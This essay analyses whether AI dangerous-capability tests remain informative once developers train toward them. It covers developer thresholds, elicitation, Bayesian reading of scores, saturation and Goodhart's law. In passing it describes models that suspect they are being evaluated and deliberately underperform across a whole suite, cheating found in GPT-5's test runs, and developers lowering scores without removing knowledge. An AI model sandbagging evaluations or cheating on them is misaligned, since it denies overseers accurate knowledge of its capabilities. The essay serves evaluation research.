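# Do dangerous-capability tests still warn once AI developers optimize against them?

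## What dangerous-capability tests are and how a score becomes a decision

A dangerous-capability suite is a fixed set of tests that an AI developer or a government institute runs to find out whether a model could do a specified kind of serious harm. For cyberattacks, the tests check whether a model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or work its way through a simulated network. For biological and chemical weapons, the tests include planning how to obtain a virus and answering laboratory questions that specialists mostly get wrong. Developers also test whether a model can automate AI research, because a model that could do its builders' work might speed up AI progress and bring every other danger sooner.

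Developers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house for its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document it published with the model in July. Outside specialists helped build many of the tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed virology tasks with the contractors Deloitte and Signature Science, and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied and graded sequence-design exercises. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 on its cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model attempts a complete multi-step attack. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Institute, Frontier Design and the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR also tested Anthropic's newest model before its release in November 2026.

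The scores matter because the big developers' safety policies tie them to action. Each policy defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards.

### The thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-1 is therefore a threshold for uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom it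 would otherwise have to recruit.

Either of two developments would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first is that models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, for reasons that plausibly trace back to automated research. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one year, and the gains compound. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain overall, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

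OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can, with no human involved, build working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or one that can invent and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development.

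The wording affects testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the current version, objects that the High level in cyber requires "automating", when models might greatly strengthen human attackers well before they automate anything. A model that makes a competent criminal ten times faster is dangerous, and a test of what the model does alone could miss that danger.

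None of these definitions contains a test score, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The definitions also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to both the novel-weapons threshold and the AI research threshold since the previous report. In practice, using a test score to decide whether a model meets a policy's definition takes a series of steps, each with its own assumption.

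### One model's results, followed through

Claude Opus 5 makes a good example, since Anthropic published most of the steps for biology.

The chain begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what and how the AI would help. For CB-1, it is someone with modest training trying to produce a known pathogen. Anthropic assumes that harm would come by roughly this route and that a lack of knowledge is what stops such a person. If the real obstacle is laboratory skill, a model that supplies knowledge changes less than its scores suggest. The suite also contains no test for a route that nobody thought of. Cyber threat models involve a similar choice about what to test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both lower barriers for newcomers and greater damage by attackers generally, and a test that suits one may be a poor test of the other.

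For CB-1, Anthropic used two long virology exercises, in which the model works through the design of a complex process for acquiring a pathogen, and a multiple-choice test with images (VCT). Another task asks the model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus but evade the screening that gene-synthesis companies apply to orders. All of these tasks are proxies for real-world abilities. Using them assumes that models that do better on the tasks are also better at the real thing. For the DNA task, Anthropic is not confident that differences in score reflect differences in real-world evasion.

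Testers then have to get the model to do its best, using prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). This is called elicitation. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 5, saved at different points in training, along with a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, and reported the highest score that any of them reached. It included the helpful-only version because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The testers assume they got close to the best the model can do. That is a big assumption, since Anthropic itself describes getting the most scientific help out of these models as challenging and error-prone even for expert researchers who know them well.

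Dangerous-capability tests also assume that the model tried. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. It used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. Such checks have not become easier. Anthropic found that, among its recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 most often said it suspected it was being evaluated, Help Net Security reports. The company concedes that this makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

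Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on the two long virology tasks and 0.59 on VCT. On the DNA task, it succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens against at least one screening method. Reading these scores as ability assumes they do not come from memorized answers or a quirk of the grading. Anthropic can defend that assumption better for some tests than for others. For example, Dyno's sequence tasks, which Anthropic used for CB-2, are based on unpublished data, so the answers cannot have been in the model's training data.

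Each score is then compared with a threshold. Anthropic had set thresholds for what it calls notable capability: above 0.80 on the long virology tasks, and at least 0.221 on VCT, which is the human expert average. For the DNA task, even the lower of two levels of concern required success on all ten pathogens. Opus 5 passed the virology threshold by 0.002 on one task and by a wider margin on the other, scored about 2.7 times the expert average on VCT, and fell short on the DNA task. It is hard to see why 0.221 would be near the point where danger begins, as the thresholds are assumed to be. It measures how experts do on a difficult quiz, while CB-1 concerns what a novice could accomplish with the model's help. Three other recent Claude models also score well above 0.221, at 0.45, 0.47 and 0.56, so passing that threshold no longer distinguishes these models from one another.

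The developer then judges whether the model has passed the threshold, which is much less mechanical than the earlier steps. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as having passed because the model is broadly more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had, as a precaution, already treated as passing. The virology scores are consistent with that decision but had little influence on it.

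Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Opus 5 shows how much discretion the judges have. One of Dyno's tasks asks for new RNA sequences that score highly on an undisclosed measurement, and Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. Opus 5 scored above that group's 75th percentile. Across the CB-2 tests, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest model in this domain, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic nonetheless judged it weaker than Mythos 5 and below the threshold, citing evidence from outside the suite. It had asked each model to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 gave up on the selectivity requirement and delivered 17 unranked designs, and the other delivered nothing.

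This may well have been the right decision, because a day of unsupervised research resembles the work of a scarce specialist more closely than a two-hour exercise does. But Anthropic had only three such runs, two of them on an early snapshot of Opus 5, and gave them more weight than the tests it had set up beforehand. In its *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again placed its model below CB-2 and said that it held the judgement "with some uncertainty".

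Outsiders have criticized this step in particular. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have counted as reaching it. METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 case did not adequately support the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

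The last step is to apply safeguards. For a model with CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests in real time, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model itself. Safety then depends on whether those measures stop the people in the threat model. The judgement also affects who can use which version of a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Everyone can use the version with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for the other. Once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, Anthropic considers the exact determination less consequential and may discuss it in less detail. Test results therefore matter most just below a threshold whose safeguards the developer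 has not yet built.

A developer can also declare a threshold met when no single model has met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that Mythos 5.2 alone did not meet the threshold, an assessment that Mowshowitz disputes. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

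### Ruling out

To rule a capability out is to conclude from a low score that a model lacks it. To rule one in is to conclude from a high score that the model has it. Developers built the early suites mainly for ruling out, and the reasoning was simple:

1. Anyone who can do the real harm can do this easier task.
2. The model cannot do the easier task.
3. So the model cannot do the real harm.

These tests are appealing because nobody has to stage anything close to a real attack. A modest exercise is enough if the model fails it. Anthropic still describes its Dyno tasks this way, calling them early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel sequences. Failing a test of a necessary skill is evidence that the model can't cause the harm, but passing doesn't show that it can, because the harm also requires other skills.

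The proposal dates from a time when models often failed such tests. Toby Shevlane and colleagues, in "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023), argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide decisions about training and deployment. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind put the idea into practice in "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities" (2024). They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, hacking and related skills, and found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. Those results are weak evidence about current models, but the reasoning became part of company policy. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* permitted deployment if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if the company had put the required safeguards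 in place.

Either premise can be false. The task may not be necessary, because the model has another way to the same end or because a human partner can do the one step the model can't. A threshold about uplift assumes such a partner, since it concerns what a person can do with the model's help. The model may also have failed only because the testers elicited its capabilities badly.

Models also stopped failing the tests. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into prepared systems to retrieve hidden strings. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development.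 This was enough for OpenAI to tighten security and pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls, even though it had not shown that Astra had the capabilities that define Critical.

Other suites have run into the same trouble. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, which is to say that the best models score so near the attainable maximum that the tests no longer separate them. People draw quite different lessons from this, and three claims in particular tend to get run together, although any one of them could be true while the others are false:

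1. A saturated suite cannot rule a capability out.
2. Rising scores reflect narrow skill at the kind of task in the suite, rather than a growing ability to do the harm.
3. A low score shows that the dangerous capability is absent, even when a developer has deliberately brought the score down.

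## How much a high or a low score should change one's mind

All three claims are about how much a score should change the mind of someone who does not yet know whether a model is dangerous, meaning that it has the capability in question. That depends on how likely a dangerous model is to get a high score and how likely a harmless model is to get one. The score is informative if these probabilities are far apart and uninformative if they are equal, however difficult the test looks.

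Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, is simplest to use with odds. A 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Then:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A test result's likelihood ratio is the chance of getting that result from a dangerous model divided by the chance of getting it from a harmless one. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the model is dangerous, one below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to red-teaming, where testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. The same arithmetic works for capability scores.

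### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that before any testing, a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless.

In the first case, no developer has trained toward the test suite. Dangerous models score high on it 95% of the time, and harmless ones 10% of the time. Out of 100 dangerous models and 900 harmless ones, 95 dangerous and 90 harmless models get high scores, so a model with a high score has a 95 in 185 chance of being dangerous, about 51%. Only 5 of the 815 models with low scores are dangerous, about 0.6%. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio gives the same answers. That ratio is 9.5 for a high score (0.95/0.10) and 1/18 for a low one (0.05/0.90).

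If developers train their models toward the suite, scores can rise by more than the underlying ability. Suppose dangerous models still score high 95% of the time, but 80% of harmless models now do too. A high score then raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 12%, while a low score reduces it to about 2.7%.

Or suppose a developer deliberately lowers its models' scores, so that only 30% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones score high. A model that scores low then has a 7.6% chance of being dangerous.

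| Invented case | High score if dangerous | High score if harmless | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched suite | 95% | 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| Models trained toward the suite | 95% | 80% | 12% | 2.7% |
| Scores deliberately lowered | 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| Every model passes | 100% | 100% | 10% | never occurs |

After training toward the suite, a low score is still decent evidence of safety, but only 185 of the 1,000 models get one, down from 815, so the test clears few of the models it should. When scores are deliberately lowered, 925 of the 1,000 models get a low score, and that score is little evidence of safety.

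The starting probability also matters. Someone who begins at 1% ends up at about 9% after a high score on the untouched suite, while someone who begins at 50% ends up at about 90%. People who agree completely about the test can therefore still disagree about the model. Anthropic's CB-1 judgement on Opus 5 rested mostly on a starting probability taken from its earlier models.

Kaur sets the acceptable probability of danger by comparing the harm of releasing a dangerous model with the harm of delaying a harmless one. If releasing the dangerous model is 100 times as bad, a developer should release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower, a probability of about 1%. In the example, only a low score on the untouched suite brings the probability that low.

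### Where the probabilities would come from

Nobody has measured these probabilities for any real dangerous-capability suite. To find out how often dangerous models score high, testers need a reference model known to have the capability, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such references for red-teaming but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. It is even harder to estimate how often harmless models score high. Testers also lack reference models for the worst capabilities, since no one has a collection of models known to be able to help a novice start a pandemic.

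Readers can't tell how much a failed red-teaming attempt should reassure them unless the developer reports how often the method succeeds against both unsafe and safe models. Suppose a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.10/0.90). If the method still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones, a failure reduces those odds by only a third (0.10/0.15).

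Running many weak tests can make up for their weakness only if they can fail for independent reasons. In that case, two low scores on untouched suites would multiply the odds by 1/18 twice, which is 1/324. But a model that detects it is being tested and deliberately underperforms can do so on every test in the suite. Kaur makes this point formally: if one strategy governs all of the model's answers, the whole set of tests can reveal no more about the danger than that strategy does. A training run that raises the scores on a dozen similar exercises at once creates the same problem. In both cases, a dozen results may provide little more evidence than one.

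So the example shows what someone must believe about a test to draw a given conclusion from it, not how likely Opus 5 is to be dangerous. Anyone who takes a high score as strong evidence of danger must believe that harmless models would rarely score high, and anyone reassured by a low score must believe that dangerous models would rarely score low.

### Ruling out and ruling in

A test is good for ruling out danger if dangerous models almost always pass it. If the test measures a skill that is necessary for the harm, and the testers elicit that skill fully, every dangerous model will pass. A model that fails then has zero probability of being dangerous, even if most harmless models also pass.

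A test is good for ruling danger in if harmless models almost never pass it. A test of a necessary skill may not meet this condition. Many people who can't build a weapon can answer questions about virology, and so can many models. When harmless models fail the test, a pass raises suspicion, as it does on the untouched suite above. As harmless models improve, the likelihood ratio for a pass falls toward 1. A pass then leaves the developer roughly as uncertain as before the test, without the reassurance it had hoped for.

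Luca Righetti's essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) imagines a chief executive facing this problem. The company's model does well on hard biology questions, but making a virus takes more than facts. So experts write a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and the model fails, which is reassuring. Next year's model passes. But a layperson might not know what to ask, or might lack the hands-on skill to follow the answers, so the company needs a test of whether the model can mentor a beginner. At each stage, people treat a failure as evidence of safety, but when a model passes, they reasonably object that the test left something out and call for a harder one. Righetti worries that models may match experts on every available test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify burdensome measures.

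Righetti proposes to work backward from a test that would convince people. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months. A large difference between the groups would be hard to explain away. One reader of the essay commented that if both groups did well, it would be bad news, but safeguards on the model would do little about it. That seems right, and it is a reason to include the internet-only group. Righetti also concedes that readers may disagree over who counts as a non-expert, or whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has likewise called for tests that can rule serious risks in as well as out.

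In the meantime, a developer that is no longer reassured can act without proof of danger. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without being sure the model needed them, and that it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Because Anthropic applied the safeguards while it was still unsure, they are not evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous.

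Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. On their account, success is conclusive but failure shows little. Their position is compatible with Righetti's, although the two seem opposed, because being able to do a task is different from being able to cause harm. A model that solves a task can do that task, but Righetti says a pass leaves open whether the model can therefore cause the harm. A failure supports a conclusion about harm only when the skill was necessary for causing it and the testers brought out the model's best performance.

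Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can know they have brought out everything a model can do. In their main example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common kind in the first results from CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity test. With better tools and prompting from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

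In the invented example, suppose poor elicitation gives a dangerous model only a 50% chance of scoring high on the untouched suite, while the testers believe the chance is 95%. A low score then leaves the probability of danger at about 6%, ten times what the testers think it is. So Barnett and Thiergart are right that a low score can be much weaker evidence than it looks, but how weak it is depends on how much ability the testers are likely to have missed and who might find it. For misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart say, testers need to consider only what human attackers could bring out, and testers who can fine-tune a model have an advantage over attackers who can't. They think the problem is worse for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had found.

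Luck also affects the score when an ability shows up only occasionally. Kaur calculates that a model which produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of producing none in a test of 520 prompts. To an attacker who can try 10,000 times, that model is almost as useful as one that produces harmful output reliably.

### What saturation is, exactly

When every model passes, the pass mark may be too low. A higher mark on the VCT virology test, for instance, might still separate Anthropic's recent models. Saturation is a more serious problem, because no pass mark will separate the best models.

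A test is saturated when the best models have almost reached the highest attainable score, which may be below 100%. If 6 of 100 items have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores 94, and a model at 93 has almost nothing left to gain. OpenAI reported that in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, many of the tasks that models often fail have checks that reject working solutions. CyberGym, a test of exploit-writing, also has faulty items. When a model scores 90% on such a test, the missing 10% may be due to errors in the test rather than room for the model to improve.

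*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines this by two conditions. The best models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be close to the test's ceiling. If only the first holds, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, five models may be stuck at 30% only until a new training method arrives, after which the test could separate models again.

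To measure this, the study takes the top five models on a benchmark's public leaderboard and compares the gap between first and fifth place with the uncertainty expected from a test of that size:

saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues applied it to 60 text benchmarks and found 29 at 0.7 or above, which they count as high or very high saturation, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

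These counts depend heavily on how the study adjusts for test size. It treats each test as though it had only the square root of its actual number of items, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. On a hypothetical 400-item test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, this adjustment gives an index of about 0.86, which is high. Counting all 400 items would lower it to about 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues reran their analysis with the full item counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore much more reliable than its finding that nearly half of them are saturated.

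The index also doesn't test the second condition of the definition, which holds automatically because the index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A benchmark on which all the models are stuck at 30% would count as highly saturated, so the 29 may include benchmarks on which scores have only stagnated. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation research, add that saturation depends on which models one compares and doesn't by itself make a benchmark invalid.

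Although the study did not examine dangerous-capability suites, one of its more consistent findings is relevant to them. Benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated, since a small test can't detect small differences. These suites can be very small; Anthropic's DNA task, for example, covers ten pathogens. The study also found no benefit from keeping test items private, but only 4 of its 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much.

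High scores on a dangerous-capability suite are what testers feared, but once the suite is saturated, they can't show whether a model could actually do the harm, because dangerous and harmless models may all score near the maximum. Testers can still use the suite to clear a small or old model that fails it, but not the newest models, which are usually the ones a developer is deciding whether to release.

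### What the score leaves out

Two models can get the same passing score on a problem even if one solves it directly and the other takes an hour of false starts. The difference is visible in the transcript, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests whether transcripts can replace scores that no longer distinguish between models.

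The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped the models by half-year and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest models of the earlier half-year all solved it. The prediction methods saw only transcripts of a model solving these easy items, so they couldn't learn anything from which items it got right. From these transcripts, they had to predict the model's ability on the harder items.

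The study measures ability with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of models together. For an item that a model can't guess, the chance of solving it is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance.

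In the best method, an AI judge compared two correct transcripts of the same task and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used many such comparisons to place each new model relative to older ones of known ability. Across 16 models and four subjects (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity), the mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. In cybersecurity alone, the errors were 0.26 and 1.39.

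The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it predicts that every new model will be exactly as able as the average model of the previous half-year. Anyone who follows AI would expect new models to be better than that, and a simple trend line might have closed much of the gap. The other ways of reading transcripts, such as measuring their length and style or having the judge score them one at a time, are a more telling comparison. Their errors ranged from 0.86 to 1.01, so comparing pairs seems to capture information that they miss.

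The method typically misses by about 0.5 units on the ability scale, the square root of its 0.26 error. The eight models from early 2026 span only about one unit in cybersecurity, from 1.1 to 2.1. So the method can show that a new model is well ahead of the last generation, but it will often rank models released around the same time in the wrong order.

The worst failure came in early 2025, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, judges working from older models placed the five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the squared error but still left it large. This is a serious weakness in a warning system, because warnings matter most when a new kind of model appears. In mathematics and science together, the method failed to beat even the weak baseline in four of ten periods.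 It did consistently well in coding and cybersecurity, but the researchers could test those only from late 2025 on.

The method also needs full transcripts. In cybersecurity, removing either the models' reasoning or their tool use from the transcripts more than tripled the error. Developers have full transcripts for their own models, but outsiders often can't see the reasoning. On coding tasks with the reasoning hidden, the method still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

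If these results hold up, a suite on which every model scores the same can still provide evidence, because its transcripts can have a likelihood ratio other than 1 even when its scores do not. But *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* predicts success only on harder items from the same benchmarks. In cybersecurity those items are capture-the-flag puzzles, and even a perfect prediction of a model's success on them would not show what it could do to a real network.

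## Why a test score drifts away from the threat when it is optimized

A score on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles works as a warning only if models that solve more puzzles are also better at breaking into real networks. Even if that is true when testers adopt the puzzles, it may stop being true once developers use the scores to decide what to build. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimize for it.

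The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". For example, if the money supply has long moved in step with prices, a government may restrict the measured money supply to hold prices down. The two may then stop moving together, because people switch to forms of money that the statistics leave out.

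The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the 2:1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects students to get a 2:1, the less useful the grade is for telling students apart.

Strathern's wording is stronger than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence implies that any test becomes worthless as soon as a developer trains toward it. Some tests remain quite useful after such training, and whether a given test does depends on how the training weakens the link between its score and the threat.

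### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. If a score is the true quantity plus random noise, a very high score is probably due partly to noise, so the true quantity is predictably lower. Anthropic reports the highest score that any snapshot of Opus 5 reached, which has this effect because the best of several results is more likely than a typical one to include a lucky run. Erring upward is sensible for a company trying to show that a model lacks a capability, but it would exaggerate the evidence that a model has one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on how agents reason about a world they are part of, describes this as the easiest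 form of Goodhart's law to correct for, because Bayes' rule shows how far to mark the score down. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both descriptions are fair, because marking scores down makes them right on average but can't show which models were lucky.

In extremal Goodhart, scores move outside the range in which they tracked the threat. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A saturated test has much the same defect, because ability can keep rising after the score has stopped. The relation between score and threat may also change. People who score well on the VCT virology test probably have laboratory experience, since that is largely how people learn such things. Opus 5 far outscored the average expert without ever having worked in a laboratory, so its score may not imply what the same score would imply about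 a virologist.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, such as training, whereas regressional and extremal Goodhart can affect someone who only chooses among finished models. Suppose pupils' results on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills everyone in test-taking, a pupil's result on one test becomes a poorer guide to their result on the other. A developer can do something similar by giving a model thousands of practice capture-the-flag challenges. The model may learn that every puzzle contains a planted flaw and that persistence will succeed, which is true of puzzles but not of real networks. Its score then rises by more than its ability to attack a company.

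A teacher can also change the grades. The equivalent in risk testing would be to train a model to choose wrong answers to questions about pathogens, which would lower its score without removing its knowledge.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the story behind the "cobra effect", British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In risk testing, the second party may be a developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards, or it may be the model. If a model recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms, its score no longer reflects its ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined what happens when a model is optimized too heavily against an imperfect automatic grader. The researchers expected no adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were too weak,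 but they warned that later models might be capable of them.

The four forms often occur together, and applying the label to a test suite doesn't show which of them are present. Ulurmak and Kurban use the taxonomy to compare failures in capability testing with failures in safety training, but they are careful not to claim that all these failures have one cause.

### A small model with numbers

A simple model shows how much the drift can matter. Suppose that

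score = threat-relevant ability + suite-specific skill

Threat-relevant ability is whatever would help someone do the harm. Suite-specific skill helps only on the test suite, such as familiarity with the puzzle format or a knack for guessing what the grader rewards. Suppose that, across the models under test, the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. Ability has a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 2 just means two points above average.

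Someone who sees a score can estimate the ability behind it:

expected ability = (score − points added by training) × variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of suite-specific skill)

If suite-specific skill varies little, with a variance of 0.25, a score of 2 implies an expected ability of 2 × 1/1.25, or 1.6. If it varies as much as ability does, with a variance of 1, the expected ability is only 1.0. If training also adds one point of suite-specific skill to every model, that point has to be subtracted from the score, and the expected ability falls to (2 − 1) × 1/2, or 0.5.

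These are averages, but a safety decision usually depends on the chance that a model's ability exceeds some level. If the harm requires an ability of 1.5, that chance falls faster than the average does.

| Invented case | Variance of suite-specific skill | Points added by training | Expected ability at a score of 2 | Chance that ability exceeds 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite-specific skill varies little | 0.25 | 0 | 1.6 | 59% |
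| It varies as much as ability | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Training also adds a point to every model | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8% |

So a score of 2 can mean that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, or that it very probably isn't.

Greater variance in suite-specific skill makes the ranking of models less reliable. An equal boost to every model leaves the ranking unchanged, so comparing models won't reveal it. But it weakens a fixed pass mark, such as Anthropic's 0.80 on the long virology tasks, because models can now reach the mark with less ability.

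However, developers are unlikely to train equally hard toward the same suite. With a suite-specific variance of 1, a model that scores 2 after receiving the extra point has an expected ability of 0.5. A model that scores 1.5 without such training has an expected ability of 0.75, so it is probably more dangerous despite its lower score.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer lowers scores. With a variance of 1 and no tampering, a score of 0 implies an expected ability of 0 and about a 2% chance that ability exceeds 1.5. If the developer has lowered every score by one point without changing ability, a score of 0 implies an expected ability of 0.5 and about an 8% chance that ability exceeds 1.5.

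### Why outsiders can't subtract the shift

Anyone who knows that training added a point can take it off again. The trouble is that outsiders see only the total.

Suppose the average score of new models is one point higher than last year's. Every model may have gained a point of real ability, or developers may have trained every model toward the suite without changing its ability. Outsiders would see the same distribution of scores either way, so testing more models on the same suite wouldn't help them tell which happened. But a model scoring 2 has an expected ability of 1.5 if ability has risen and 0.5 if it hasn't.

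Economists have studied this problem in other settings. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) gives the example of a search engine that has to estimate how relevant a site is from data that also reflect how easily the site's owners can make it look relevant. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a related model in which, as the rewards for a high result grow, results become more informative about people's ability to game the measure and less informative about what they would have done anyway. In that model, showing the results to more observers can also make them less informative to the original observers. If that carries over to AI, a cyber suite may give safety officials a poorer warning once customers and investors also read the scores.

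In *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a formula that predicts something from inputs that people can alter at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights on the inputs. Doubling an input's weight therefore quadruples its contribution to the bias, because people alter it twice as much and each unit of alteration moves the prediction twice as far. They show that a designer who knows the costs can build a formula that accounts for the manipulation. To do this for a dangerous-capability suite, the designer would need to know how much it costs a developer to move the score by another point, and outsiders don't know that.

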